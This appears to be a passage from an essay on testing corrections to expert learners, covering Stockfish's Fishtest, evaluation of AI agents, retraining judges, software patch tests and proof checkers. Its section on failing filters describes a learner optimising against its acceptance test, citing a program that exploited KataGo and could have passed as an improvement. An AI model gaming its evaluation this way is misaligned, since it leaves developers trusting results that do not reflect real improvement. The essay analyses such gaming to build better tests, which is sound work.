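Testers can play both versions of Stockfish from the same opening and count the points. A doctor can't return a patient to the same condition to try a second treatment, and a company that accepts one plan can't see how the rejected one would have gone. Even repeatable tasks can be expensive to test. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the sequential test to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, where a single trial may cost between one cent and one dollar. At those prices, the 78,172 trials in the Stockfish example would cost between about $780 and $78,000, not counting the time needed to judge each result.

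Experiments can replace games when the expected effect is large. Suppose half of patients recover under the current treatment. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, and about 9,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 52%. An expert learner's remaining mistakes may each have a small effect, so ordinary experiments will often miss the corrections that would help it.

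Corrections can instead be tested on recorded cases, which takes fewer resources. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) applies a sequential test to programs that control machines and keep retraining themselves. Judges that take no part in the training score each new version on recorded situations, and the test uses those scores to determine whether to keep it. Among 76 pairs of versions, the test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 real declines. In the main runs, it used less than half the computation needed to score every record.

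With no errors in 59 cases, the true rate of false acceptance could still be about 5%. A larger problem is that the study defined a real improvement as a higher score on the full collection of records. The test efficiently and accurately identified changes that raised that score, but machines that score well on old records might still do badly in new conditions.

Software is closer to chess, because a programmer can run a proposed repair against a set of tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates such tests by the share of correct repairs they accept and the share of incorrect ones they reject. A test can detect the original fault and still do badly on both measures. Suppose a program sorts names wrongly when two are identical. A test with one pair of identical names might accept a repair that still fails when three names are identical. It might also reject a correct repair because it words an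 error message differently.

Computer-checked proofs are the closest equivalent to chess endgame tables. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones, so a weak mathematician or program can correct a strong one without anyone having to trust the corrector's judgement. The checker can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what people meant to prove. For example, a flawless proof might show that a program always returns a sorted list, even though the program only ever returns an empty one. People also can't write most aims in medicine or management as theorems.

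In other fields, the only way to test a correction may be to wait for the outcome. Forecasters and investors can keep records of their disagreements and score them later. But a single outcome proves little about a decision, and by the time enough outcomes arrive, the learner may have changed, so the record would describe disagreements with an older version.

### When the filter itself fails

People who want their changes accepted can exploit a filter without intending to cheat. A volunteer who submits twenty variants of a worthless idea has a 64% chance that at least one passes Fishtest's first test, though only about a 1% chance that one passes both. The rules limit some of this. Volunteers may combine at most two small changes that narrowly failed into one test, and they need approval to use the more lenient simplification test for other purposes, because the maintainers don't want it to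 become people's "preferred toy". Fishtest also checks for volunteer machines with statistically unusual results.

A learner that optimises against the acceptance test is harder to handle. Amateurs could beat the program that attacked KataGo's ring-shaped groups, but it would easily have passed as a new version of KataGo if KataGo's developers had tested it only against the old one. Winning against one opponent is good evidence of general strength only if nobody has trained the program to exploit that opponent.

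In the Lichess forum thread *Quick question*, a user raised a milder form of this worry about Stockfish. Someone replied that developers test proposed changes against the latest development version and run larger progress tests against the last full release. Both opponents are closely related to the new version, so tournaments and rating lists with unrelated engines provide a better check.

When both versions share a blind spot, the filter can also reject a correction that would remove it. Suppose a flaw loses Stockfish one point in every 10,000 ordinary games. By the same calculation, a perfect repair would pass both tests less than once in 600 tries. But Fishtest lets developers choose their own starting positions. If a player has found positions where the flaw loses one point in every ten games, the repair could pass a test that starts from them after about 1,100 games. The maintainers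 would then have to decide how much such positions matter and check that the repair does no harm elsewhere.
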